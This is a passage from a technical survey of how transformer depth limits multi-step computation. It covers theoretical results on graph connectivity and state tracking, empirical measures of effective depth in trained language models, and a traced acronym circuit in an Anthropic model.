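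Theorems about what transformers can do also have large constants. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with d layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. This bound is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers but only one node for 20. The method also needs about n³ tokens for n nodes, or roughly a billion for 1,024.

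### From doubling to tripling

A layer's progress depends on what it matches and what it copies. Suppose the result stored at each position covers a distance r.

| What the layer does | New distance | After three layers, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the node reached so far and copies its single link | r + 1 | 4 |
| Finds the node reached so far and copies the whole stored result | 2r | 8 |
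| Finds any position whose stored region overlaps, and copies that whole region | 3r | 27 |

The tree-climbing model uses the first method, and pointer doubling is the second. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found something close to pointer doubling in a six-layer transformer trained on graphs of up to 41 nodes. The model was given a start and a goal and had to output the next node on a path between them.

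At each node's position, the model stores a set of nodes that can be reached from that node. If node 1's set includes 3, and node 3's set includes 5, one attention step can add 5 to node 1's set. Each layer merges two sets, so the sets can double in size with each layer. To test whether the model works this way, the researchers traced the important attention steps in 2,000 examples. They used graphs built to require a particular number of steps, and for every such number, merging accounted for 92% to 99% of the examples. In an untrained network, it accounted for at most 5%.

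The sets could double in every layer, but often they didn't. Only 69% to 86% of the merges joined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues explain that the model had more layers than it needed, so training didn't push it to merge as fast as possible. Perfect doubling in six layers would have reached 64 steps, but a second model, trained only on problems of up to 12 steps, was right 96% of the time at 14 steps and only about half the time at 17.

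The third method appears in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Two regions of radius r overlap if their centres are at most 2r apart, and copying the other region extends the reach by another r, to 3r. Each layer therefore triples the distance, so L layers can reach a distance of $3^L$.

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes in a graph are connected if connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. The simplified model has no MLPs and keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a running sum. They also proved that if its weights aren't negative, the model can't handle every graph with longer distances. Their trained models hit the same limit without this restriction. With two layers, predictions were at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 links apart and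 unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

### Looking ahead before each move

A model that writes out its search has less to do in each forward pass. In depth-first search, it follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end. From a dead end, it goes back to the last node with an untried branch. It writes every move as a token, so the number of layers doesn't limit the number of moves.

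*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to choose each move efficiently. The first layer copies information from the previous token, so that each edge and each past move is available at a single position. In the second layer, one head pushes the output towards unvisited neighbours and another pushes it towards going back. The two heads work in parallel, and the first has the stronger effect, so the model goes back only when there are no unvisited neighbours.

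A single layer can do the same job only if it is much larger. The number of heads times the width times the bits per number measures how much information one position can receive in a layer. With N nodes, this product must be proportional to N² for one layer in the worst case, while the two-layer design needs only about N log N.

Further layers allow the model to check whether the goal is close before it chooses a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look

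$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 131,073 with 20. But this doesn't guarantee an equally large saving in the number of moves, because the goal may lie beyond the horizon at most forks, and the method doesn't always choose the shortest of the promising branches.

Ma and Sojoudi designed the look-ahead by hand and didn't train a model to do it. In the two-layer version, they trained only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. After training, this version chose a correct move in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs of 16 nodes.

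### Combining a hundred shuffles

Transformers can combine shuffles in this way, as well as pointers and sets of nodes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects to predict the order of the objects after each shuffle. Most of the experiments used a 12-layer Pythia model, so applying one shuffle per layer could not have covered the whole sequence.

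Shuffles can be grouped freely as long as their order stays the same:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

A model can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since $2^7$ is 128.

To test whether the models did this, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle and ran the model again. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the beginning of the text up to a chosen position. In a tree of this kind, information about the first shuffle travels twice as far with each layer, so they should have to restore about twice as many positions each time, and the results showed this pattern. The share of final orders they could read from the activations also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Both findings fit a tree, though the researchers caution that the real mechanism may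 be more complicated. They found no sign that any model processed the shuffles one at a time.

Any shuffle can be written as a series of swaps, and knowing whether the total number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the possible orders. Some models computed this in early layers and used a tree for the rest. Models that used only the tree generally did better on longer sequences. Two models with the same architecture, layer count and training examples could learn different circuits for this task just because they saw the examples in a different order.

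### Steps that can't be merged

All these shortcuts require the model to merge two steps without using the first step's starting point. Two links combine into a longer link and two shuffles combine into another shuffle, and the result takes no more space to store than one of the originals. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes such tasks with a finite monoid, a finite set of actions with a rule for combining any two into another. Finite monoids cover exactly the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can perform, and merging steps pairwise in a tree works for all of them.

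Some of these tasks can't be done in many fewer layers than that. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed number of layers could handle sequences of every length only if NC¹ equals TC⁰.

Merging becomes impractical when a step can start from too many states. Suppose each step updates 40 on-off values according to a complicated rule. A table that combines two steps would need about a trillion entries, one for each starting state. Some rules have a compact formula that makes the table unnecessary, but for others, such as Rule 110, nobody knows a general shortcut.

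The links also have to be at token positions, where attention can reach them. A fact stored in the weights has no token position of its own, so a model can't build shortcuts between stored facts as it can between links in a prompt. This may be partly why two-hop recall is so much harder for models than following a chain in the prompt.

Language models are also restricted because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Doubling works in the k-hop task because every hop leads backward. If a pointer leads forward, its position can't attend to the target. The graph-search and connectivity experiments avoided this problem by letting every position attend to every other, as did the design for looking ahead. A language model would have to follow forward pointers at later positions, for example at the tokens of the question.

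### What training finds

A proof that some set of weights can solve a task doesn't show that training will find those weights. With three objects, for instance, a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of shuffles, because the model only has to keep track of two simple counts. Li and colleagues found no model that did this.

Search becomes much harder to learn as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random starting points for each graph size. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum size approached 50 nodes, although eight layers are more than enough for the merging method. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the parameter count from about 1 million to 60 million didn't reliably reduce the training needed. Models that wrote out their search needed only three or four layers but still had trouble with larger graphs.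 All these networks are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show what a large language model could learn.

Training examples can determine which method a model learns. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict which nodes are connected in random graphs of 20 nodes, and it did almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs consisting of two separate chains of ten nodes, it failed nearly every time, even though no two connected nodes were more than 9 links apart. It had learned to treat nodes with many links as connected, which is usually right in a random graph.

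This happened because some training graphs contained connected nodes more than 9 links apart. Two layers can't trace such a connection, so the model could only get these examples right by guessing from the number of links. When the researchers removed those graphs, the same architecture learned to trace connections and succeeded on the separate chains. Removing too many graphs also hurt performance, because models trained without distances near their limit didn't learn to handle them.

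*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that a task is easy, because predictions of easiness often rest on hand-made constructions that training may never find. For example, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones is in TC⁰, yet the small transformers in the study failed to learn the training examples. The models in the shuffling experiments did learn to tell odd from even, perhaps because training gave them the correct result after every shuffle.

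## Whether trained models use their layers in sequence

A model with enough layers to run a long chain of steps may not learn to do so. Its layers might build on one another, or each might add a small correction to a partly formed answer. Effective depth, the number of layers whose work depends on the results of earlier layers, should distinguish these cases. In a 20-layer model, it would be 19 if every layer after the first depended on earlier results, and zero if all 20 layers could compute their updates from the embedding alone, which the residual stream would then sum.

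### Composition or correction

The architecture supports the case for composition. Information moves only up the stack, so when one result depends on another, the model has to compute them in order. Induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit show that trained models do this. Deeper models also tend to perform better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that layer count predicted their scores even after controlling for other aspects of size.

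The architecture also supports the correction view. Every layer adds directly to the vector that the unembedding reads, so a layer can improve the prediction without any other layer using its output. Higher layers also have less power to change the stream's direction, because at the start of training all sublayers write vectors of about the same size, while the running sum they add to grows with each layer. Higher layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages large weights. The better scores of deeper models also fit this view, since many corrections should improve the prediction more than a few would.

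Early evidence for correction came from experiments that deliberately damaged language models, which proved about as robust as the image networks Veit and colleagues had studied. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Lad and colleagues found that models cope well with a skipped layer or two swapped neighbours, except near the bottom and top of the stack. The main exception in this work was mathematics, where performance fell much more.

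### The upper half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues concentrated on mathematics because composition seemed most likely there. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school problems from the GSM8K dataset.

They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the lower half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

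The direction of the updates changed at about the same place. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens features already present, a negative value suggests that it erases them, and a value near zero suggests that it adds something new. Much of the lower half of the layers tended to erase features, while the upper half strengthened them. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide, because an update that erases one feature and writes another can look like plain erasure.

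Skipping layers gave more direct evidence. The researchers ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

$$E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

Here $u_l$ is the layer's normal update and $\bar{u}_l$ is its update in the run without layer s. If the update is normally (3, 4) and becomes (3, 1), the change has length 3 and the normal update has length 5, so E is 0.6. They recorded the largest value over all token positions and prompts so that they would not miss a connection the model uses only occasionally.

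Skipping a layer in the lower half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. The change was much smaller when the skipped layer was in the upper half, although the effect on the model's output was about the same. The upper layers therefore matter to the output but mostly don't depend on one another.

In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Apart from a few layers at the top, skipping layers in the upper half had almost no effect, so the upper half doesn't seem to produce intermediate results for later tokens to use. The logit lens results fit this account, since the predictions began to approach the model's final answer around the middle of the stack.

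The model may still have circuits with several steps. When the researchers removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, they found scattered pairs of layers with strong direct connections, as they would expect from induction heads. The layers in a pair were not always close together.

### More hops, same layers

To test whether models use higher layers for questions with more hops, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

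$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens. If the effects in a four-layer model are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. The researchers used 20 examples for each number of hops in a set of multi-hop questions, and 20 for each difficulty level in a set of mathematics problems. The score rose with neither.

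They also examined single problems in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they replaced the residual stream at one token with an average vector to find how far up the stack the model needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, the model needed every number until about the middle layer. If it had worked through the calculation in order, it should have needed the numbers for later steps beyond that point. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

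A depth score that stays flat as hops are added rules out a model that gives each hop its own share of the layers, but it doesn't rule out every kind of composition. A model that combines links in parallel can follow eight of them in three layers, so extra hops might barely change the score. A small circuit could also move up a few layers without much changing an average over all the model's activity. On family stories, Curth and colleagues did find that models adapted somewhat to the number of hops, mostly by starting earlier.

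Training also seems to affect whether models use their layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and all the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a looped transformer, particularly when it wasn't trained to predict the wording of the questions. Finetuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce the effect. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to use their depth this way, even if general language training rarely leads them to.

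### Putting a number on effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) quantified these patterns with three measures in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* The first marks the layer where cosine similarity changes from negative to positive. The other two compare the logit lens's prediction with the model's final prediction. One marks the layer where the gap between them falls below half its maximum, and the other marks the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for base models on everyday text, as a share of each model's layers.

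| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Cosine similarity | Lens: gap | Lens: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Effective depth, measured by cosine similarity, rises from 17 layers in the smallest model to 44 in the largest, but stays at roughly 60–70% of the total. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. They also find no clear increase in effective depth in models trained to write long chains of thought, or on contest mathematics compared with easier tasks.

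The choice of measure matters more than any of these comparisons. The 64-layer model has an effective depth of 44, 61 or 62, depending on the measure. All three measures locate a change in the model's behaviour without testing whether one layer depends on another. They are also somewhat unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 28-layer model, the measure based on the gap put the effective depth at layer 21 on everyday text, layer 2 on school mathematics and layer 25 on contest mathematics.

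Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for something else. They compare the accumulated residual stream at every pair of layers, including each layer with itself, and divide 1 by the average similarity. The result can't get very high because later sums contain earlier ones. After 20 layers, half of the stream's updates were already there after ten, so the two sums have a similarity of 0.5 even if all the updates are equally large and unrelated. In that ideal case, the effective depth of L layers is

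$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is 1.90 for 20 layers and never reaches 2. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored lower still, largely because their updates were correlated. A score of 1.5 for a 40-layer model would therefore not mean that 38 of its layers were idle.

### Stretching the same computation

Comparing a shallow model with a deeper one is another way to find out what extra layers do. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's.

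Layers at the same relative height in the two models matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the larger model used its 20 extra layers for new steps at the end, its first 28 layers should have matched the smaller model's one by one, and the rest should have had no good match. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. However, a best match can still be imperfect, and the part the map fails to predict could include new results.

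Stretching can also occur when the steps depend on one another. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026), Doshi, Zhou and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on artificial languages with a known structure. Each sentence has 16 tokens and comes from a four-level tree in which every symbol expands into two symbols on the level below. The best method for predicting the next token, belief propagation, passes evidence up the tree and then back down to that token. This takes seven steps, three up and four down, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

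For comparison, the researchers built an idealised network that performs one of these steps per layer. Using linear maps, they could predict its internal states from the trained transformers' layers, and the layers matched in order. They then trained transformers with different numbers of layers and measured how similarly each layer represented a sentence and its translation into a second artificial language. The similarity peaked in the middle layers, where belief propagation reaches the levels of the tree that both languages share. In deeper models, the same similarity profile was spread across all the layers. A model still needs a minimum number of layers to predict as well as possible.

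A deeper model that looks like a stretched version of a shallower one may still use its layers in sequence. A 14-layer model, for example, could run the same seven steps as the shallower model and use about two layers for each.

Because the trees always have the same shape, a model can replace the whole downward pass with a single update, which reduces the total to five steps. Some of the 8-layer transformers learned a method resembling this shortcut. The method a model learned depended on the amount of training data and on how often its sentences mixed the two languages.

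### Why loss falls as layers are added

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for a general law relating layer count to loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. They considered that a model might use its layers to compose increasingly abstract results, to follow a smooth path in small steps, or to average many similar attempts at the same update.

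In Pythia-410M, the middle layers all turned the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining tokens, mostly at the start of a document, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the layers worked by composition, many easy tokens should instead finish early, and deeper models should add new kinds of processing on top of familiar lower layers. The first and last layers did behave differently, turning the stream by almost 90 degrees in models of every size.

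The researchers then fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how model size and data affect loss:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + c_0$$

Here m is the width, L the number of layers and D the amount of training data. The estimated exponent for layers, $\alpha_L$, is 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the second term and doesn't change the others. If that term were 0.1 in a total loss of 2.5, doubling the layers would reduce the loss only to 2.45.

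Averaging across layers would explain an exponent of 1. If L layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the average has 1/L of the variance of a single estimate. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so the avoidable loss is also proportional to 1/L.

Small steps along a smooth path would usually give an exponent of 3 once training is complete. Liu and colleagues confirmed the difference by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent was close to 1 when the 128-layer network's layers had unrelated weights, and reached 3 under some conditions when they all had the same weights. In Pythia, neighbouring updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't suggest a smooth path.

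Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, found the same law in a simplified transformer that has to average the labels of the two most relevant items in its context. Its loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{loss}_L = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the error the layers share. With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss would be 0.24 for 20 layers and 0.22 for 40. Extra layers can't reduce the loss below 0.2, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

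However, every layer in this model reads the same unchanged context, so the layers can't build on one another. The result shows that averaging can produce the law, but it doesn't show that language models mainly average. Peng and colleagues report similar signs of the law in versions of the model that are closer to a standard transformer.

Liu and colleagues describe a form of composition that would fit their data, in which layers could form groups that average internally and act in sequence. Their example is Pythia-12B completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". When they corrupted the landmark's name and restored single activations, two groups of layers stood out. The lower group seems to retrieve information about the landmark, and the higher one seems to pick out the city. If a deeper model had the same two groups with more layers in each, its loss would fall in inverse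 proportion to depth, but the circuit would still have two main steps.

### Computation that several layers produce together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly how much layers depend on one another. Let h be the residual stream entering a pair of layers, and let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the updates that the lower and the higher layer compute from whatever they receive. The connected component of the pair is

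$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

This is the higher layer's update when the lower layer is present, minus its update when the lower layer is missing. It is zero if the two updates are the same.

In the earlier example of two nonlinear layers, h is 1, the lower layer adds 1, and the higher layer adds 0.5 only if the lower layer is present. The connected component is therefore 0.5. If the higher layer always added 0.5, the connected component would be 0, although the final output would be 2.5 in both cases.

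For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. Let $F^{S}$ be the output when only the layers in S run, in their usual order, and $F^{\emptyset}$ the unchanged input. For three layers,

$$U_{123} = F^{123} - (F^{12} + F^{13} + F^{23}) + (F^{1} + F^{2} + F^{3}) - F^{\emptyset}$$

A component's order is the number of layers in its group. To compare models, the researchers divide the component's size by the size of the last layer's actual update. In the two-layer example, this gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The normalised value can exceed 1 and isn't a percentage.

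They studied seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, with 16 to 32 layers, at several points in training. For Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the typical values were:

| Order | At the start of training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The values grew during training at all five orders in all seven models. In Pythia-1.4B, the model tracked most closely, the growth became clear only after about 2 billion tokens. Layers with random weights thus depend on each other to some extent, but most of the dependence among larger groups develops during training.

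To check whether models need these components, Kim and Lim deleted them from the residual stream and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. Deleting the connected component raised perplexity more in all 35 cases. At order six in Pythia-410M, perplexity rose by a factor of 19.8, compared with 9.4 for the random vector. The difference was largest at order three in Pythia-6.9B, where the factors were 809 and 2.0, and was generally small in Amber.

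A random vector is a lenient control, though, because most random directions may have little effect on the model's output. A stricter test of whether the joint part is special would remove an equally large part of a layer's update that doesn't depend on the other layers.

The method would also miss a connection from layer 3 to layer 17, for example, because Kim and Lim examined only adjacent layers, in groups of at most six. They kept the groups small because each additional layer doubles the number of runs, and a group of six already needs 64. Many of these runs leave out several layers at once, which puts the remaining layers in situations that never arise in normal use.

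### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

For two adjacent layers, Kim and Lim's normalised measure is essentially the same as Csordás and colleagues' skipping measure E. Both divide the change in the higher layer's update by that update's normal size. Csordás and colleagues report the largest value over positions and prompts, while Kim and Lim report averages. The studies therefore seem to disagree mainly because one emphasises how dependence varies with depth, while the other emphasises how it grows during training.

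Most of Kim and Lim's models even show a similar division of the stack. For each model, they removed the block of four layers with the strongest connections and, separately, the block with the weakest:

| Model | Layers | Strongest block | Perplexity without it | Weakest block | Perplexity without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 5–8 | 15,978 | 18–21 | 156 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3–6 | 8,146 | 22–25 | 40 |
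| OLMo-1B | 16 | 1–4 | 2,866 | 7–10 | 174 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 27–30 | 45 | 3–6 | 41 |

The strongest block was also near the bottom in the other three Pythia models. This agrees with the finding that Llama's lower layers build on one another more than its upper layers do. Amber is the exception, with its strongest block near the top.

The conflict with averaging is more direct, because Liu and colleagues also studied Pythia-410M. If its layers computed independent estimates of the same update, the connected components would be zero. The second-order components are typically 0.62, which rules out strict independence. Averaging within groups of layers remains possible if the layers also depend on one another to some extent.

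But dependence alone doesn't prove that layers compose new results. Suppose the right output is 10, the stream starts at 0, and every layer closes half the remaining gap. The first layer adds 5 and the second adds 2.5. Without the first, the second would have added 5, so its update depends heavily on the first. The normalised connected component is 1, and it stays at 1 for groups of three, four or six layers, even though the layers only correct the same number. If each layer closed just a tenth of the gap, the value would be 0.11 for two layers and almost zero for six. In this simple picture, large corrections explain Kim and Lim's results far more easily than tiny ones do.

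A high value at order six doesn't imply a chain of six steps either. Five layers could each detect a different word in parallel, and the sixth could write something only if all five had succeeded. Removing any of the five would stop the sixth from writing, so the normalised value would again be 1. But no path through this circuit would include more than two of the six layers. Finding the length of the chain would require tracing which layers read from which, in addition to showing that the last layer depends on all the others.

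### Growing a model during training

Effective depth also depends on how a model is trained. One method starts with a few layers and adds more during training. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version called MIDAS, which copies a block of layers in the middle of the model and inserts the copy next to the original. The two blocks then develop separately. Copying the last block instead would disturb the roles that layers near the output normally have.

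In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) compared MIDAS with ordinary training and with their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, added in blocks of four.

| Training | Loss on new text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
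| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

All three models predict text about equally well, but the grown models are better at reasoning. Further training on mathematical text narrowed the gap on word problems, where the ordinary model then scored 23.3% and LIDAS 24.6%. On the simple reasoning tasks, both grown models still led the ordinary model by at least ten percentage points.

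The grown models also made more use of their upper layers. Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer to read an answer from that layer. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the grown models run a longer chain of different steps. Swapping neighbouring blocks of four layers in the middle did fairly little damage, so the order of the blocks isn't critical. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers did much more, especially across the boundary between two blocks. The layers within each block have recurring roles. For instance, the third layer draws directly on almost all the layers before it. Kapl and colleagues compare this to a looped transformer, except that here the repeated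 layers are free to differ.

### Later turns of an agent's work

Most of these experiments used single questions or passages of text. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studied models working as agents, which use tools and take many turns to complete a task. The tasks involved research, programming and data tables.

Cui and Luo skipped individual layers of a 48-layer Qwen3 model during a multi-turn programming task. In the first turn, few layers depended strongly on one another, and the middle and upper layers had little effect on later tokens. By the fourth turn, dependencies were much denser and extended to higher layers, and layers 10 to 45 were considerably more important. The same shift appeared in two separate sets of tasks and in a second model, Minimax-M2. In later turns, layer updates also switched more often between strengthening and erasing what was in the residual stream.

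Cui and Luo also calculated effective depth for each type of task, and the measures again disagreed. Qwen3's effective depth was 40–42% of its layers by cosine similarity but 92–98% by the logit lens. GLM-4.5-Air's effective depth by cosine similarity was 28% for research and 74% for both programming and tables. The type of task can therefore make a large difference in some models and almost none in others.

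Cui and Luo attribute the change between turns to the growing complexity of the task. But the text also gets longer with every turn, and their measure of dependence takes the maximum over token positions. A longer text is therefore more likely to produce a high value, even if the model processes the typical token in the same way. They checked their result on different tasks and models but did not hold text length constant. Padding the first turn with irrelevant text to match the length of the fourth would help separate the two explanations.

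## A circuit in a model of about twenty layers

Measures such as effective depth average over everything a model does, so they don't show what any one circuit looks like. Ameisen and colleagues traced one circuit in detail in Anthropic's 18-layer model, which completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym and had to build it from the words in the name.

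### From three words to "DAG"

The model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, which leaves "dag" as a single token, so the model produces all three letters in one forward pass. Anthropic numbers the layers from 0 to 17, and layer 0 has no MLP, so features can only be in layers 1 to 17.

Three main paths lead to the output, one from each word that supplies a letter. An underscore in a feature's name stands for a letter that the feature doesn't specify.

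| Order | Features | Token position | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Digital", "Analytics", "Group" | The word itself | Probably early |
| 2 | "say D_", "say _A", and a counterpart for the G | Last token | 13 or above for "say _A" |
| 3 | "say DA_" | Last token | 13 or above |
| 4 | "say DAG" | Last token | 13 or above |
| 5 | Output "dag" | Last token | After layer 17 |

The placing of the word features is an inference from the researchers' general observation that features for specific tokens are common in early layers.

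The longest named route starts at the token "Analytics" and passes through the "Analytics" features, "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG". It has five links, more than twice the average path length of 2.3 for the capital analogy in the same model. The features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" need at least three different layers because each drives the next, and only five layers are available. Most of the chain is therefore in the model's top layers.

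Every group of features also has a direct edge to the output. The "Digital" features, for example, raise the score of "dag" through attention heads, with no other MLP feature in between. Two other groups, one for being in an acronym and one for being in an acronym that starts with N, also raise the score.

The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Its N is already in the prompt, so the model has to begin with the second word. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph. If so, the graph omits the step that determines which word comes next.

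Each named group can contain several features. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter matters here, and all three drive the same later features. The "say D_" group has six features and the "say _A" group has one.

### Suppressing one group at a time

To test the graph, the researchers set each feature in one group to the negative of its normal activation and measured the effect on later groups and the output. Suppressing a word's features this way weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected of a group that combines the two letters.

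Some of this agreement follows from the method. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is nearly certain to match the graph. They point out that effects further along are more informative. If suppressing "Analytics" weakens "say _A", that confirms little, but if it also weakens "say DA_", that is evidence for the chain.

Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. Suppressing "say _A" five times as strongly did have an effect. The researchers attribute the weak first result partly to the group having only one feature and partly to it acting through "say DA_". The stronger test shows that the output can depend on "say _A", but it pushes the feature far outside its normal range, so it is weaker evidence of how much the feature normally contributes.

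A second experiment tested which layers the chain runs through. Subtracting a cross-layer feature's output from each layer could count its effect twice, because a change in a lower layer may already alter the higher ones. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once and held them fixed, so the change had no further effects inside those layers. The layers above the range ran normally.

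They suppressed each "Analytics" feature this way, always starting the range at layer 1 but varying its last layer. If the range ends at layer 10, the "say" features can still respond, so the effect includes both the chain and the direct route. If it ends at layer 17, all the MLP outputs are fixed, and only the direct route remains. The effect should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approaches the top. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the decrease to the "say" features, which can't respond once the range includes them.

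For each group, the researchers chose to show the suppression results from the range with the largest effect on the output. The tests are therefore better evidence for the direction of each connection than for its size.

### From hundreds of nodes to a few boxes

The prompt has eight tokens, counting the one that marks capitals. At the transcoder's average of 88 active features per token, the full graph would have about 700 features. Adding 136 error nodes (one per token for each of 17 MLPs) and eight embeddings brings the estimate to about 850 nodes.

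Pruning makes such a graph readable in two stages. The software first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps the top nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then ranks the edges between those nodes in the same way and keeps enough to account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

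Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a similar prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph has about a ninth as many nodes as the largest but two-thirds of its completeness. Adding the next 28 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, while adding the last 99 raises it by only 0.04. The discarded nodes are individually weak but matter together. The graph with 236 nodes reaches a completeness of 0.87, so pruning accounts for at least 0.17 of the 0.30 shortfall at the default setting.

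A feature that strongly suppresses the answer survives pruning, because negative edges contribute fully to influence. Pruning can remove a step carried by many weak features, even if the model depends on that step.

The diagram of named groups is smaller still, because the researchers choose which of the remaining nodes to include. They deliberately don't score these diagrams for completeness, since the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise an addition prompt as mathematics. The number of steps in a diagram therefore depends partly on what the researchers found interesting.

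Each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. The graph for "DAG" can show how the model built that acronym, but not whether it would build a four-letter one the same way.

### Recalling a fact in 18 layers

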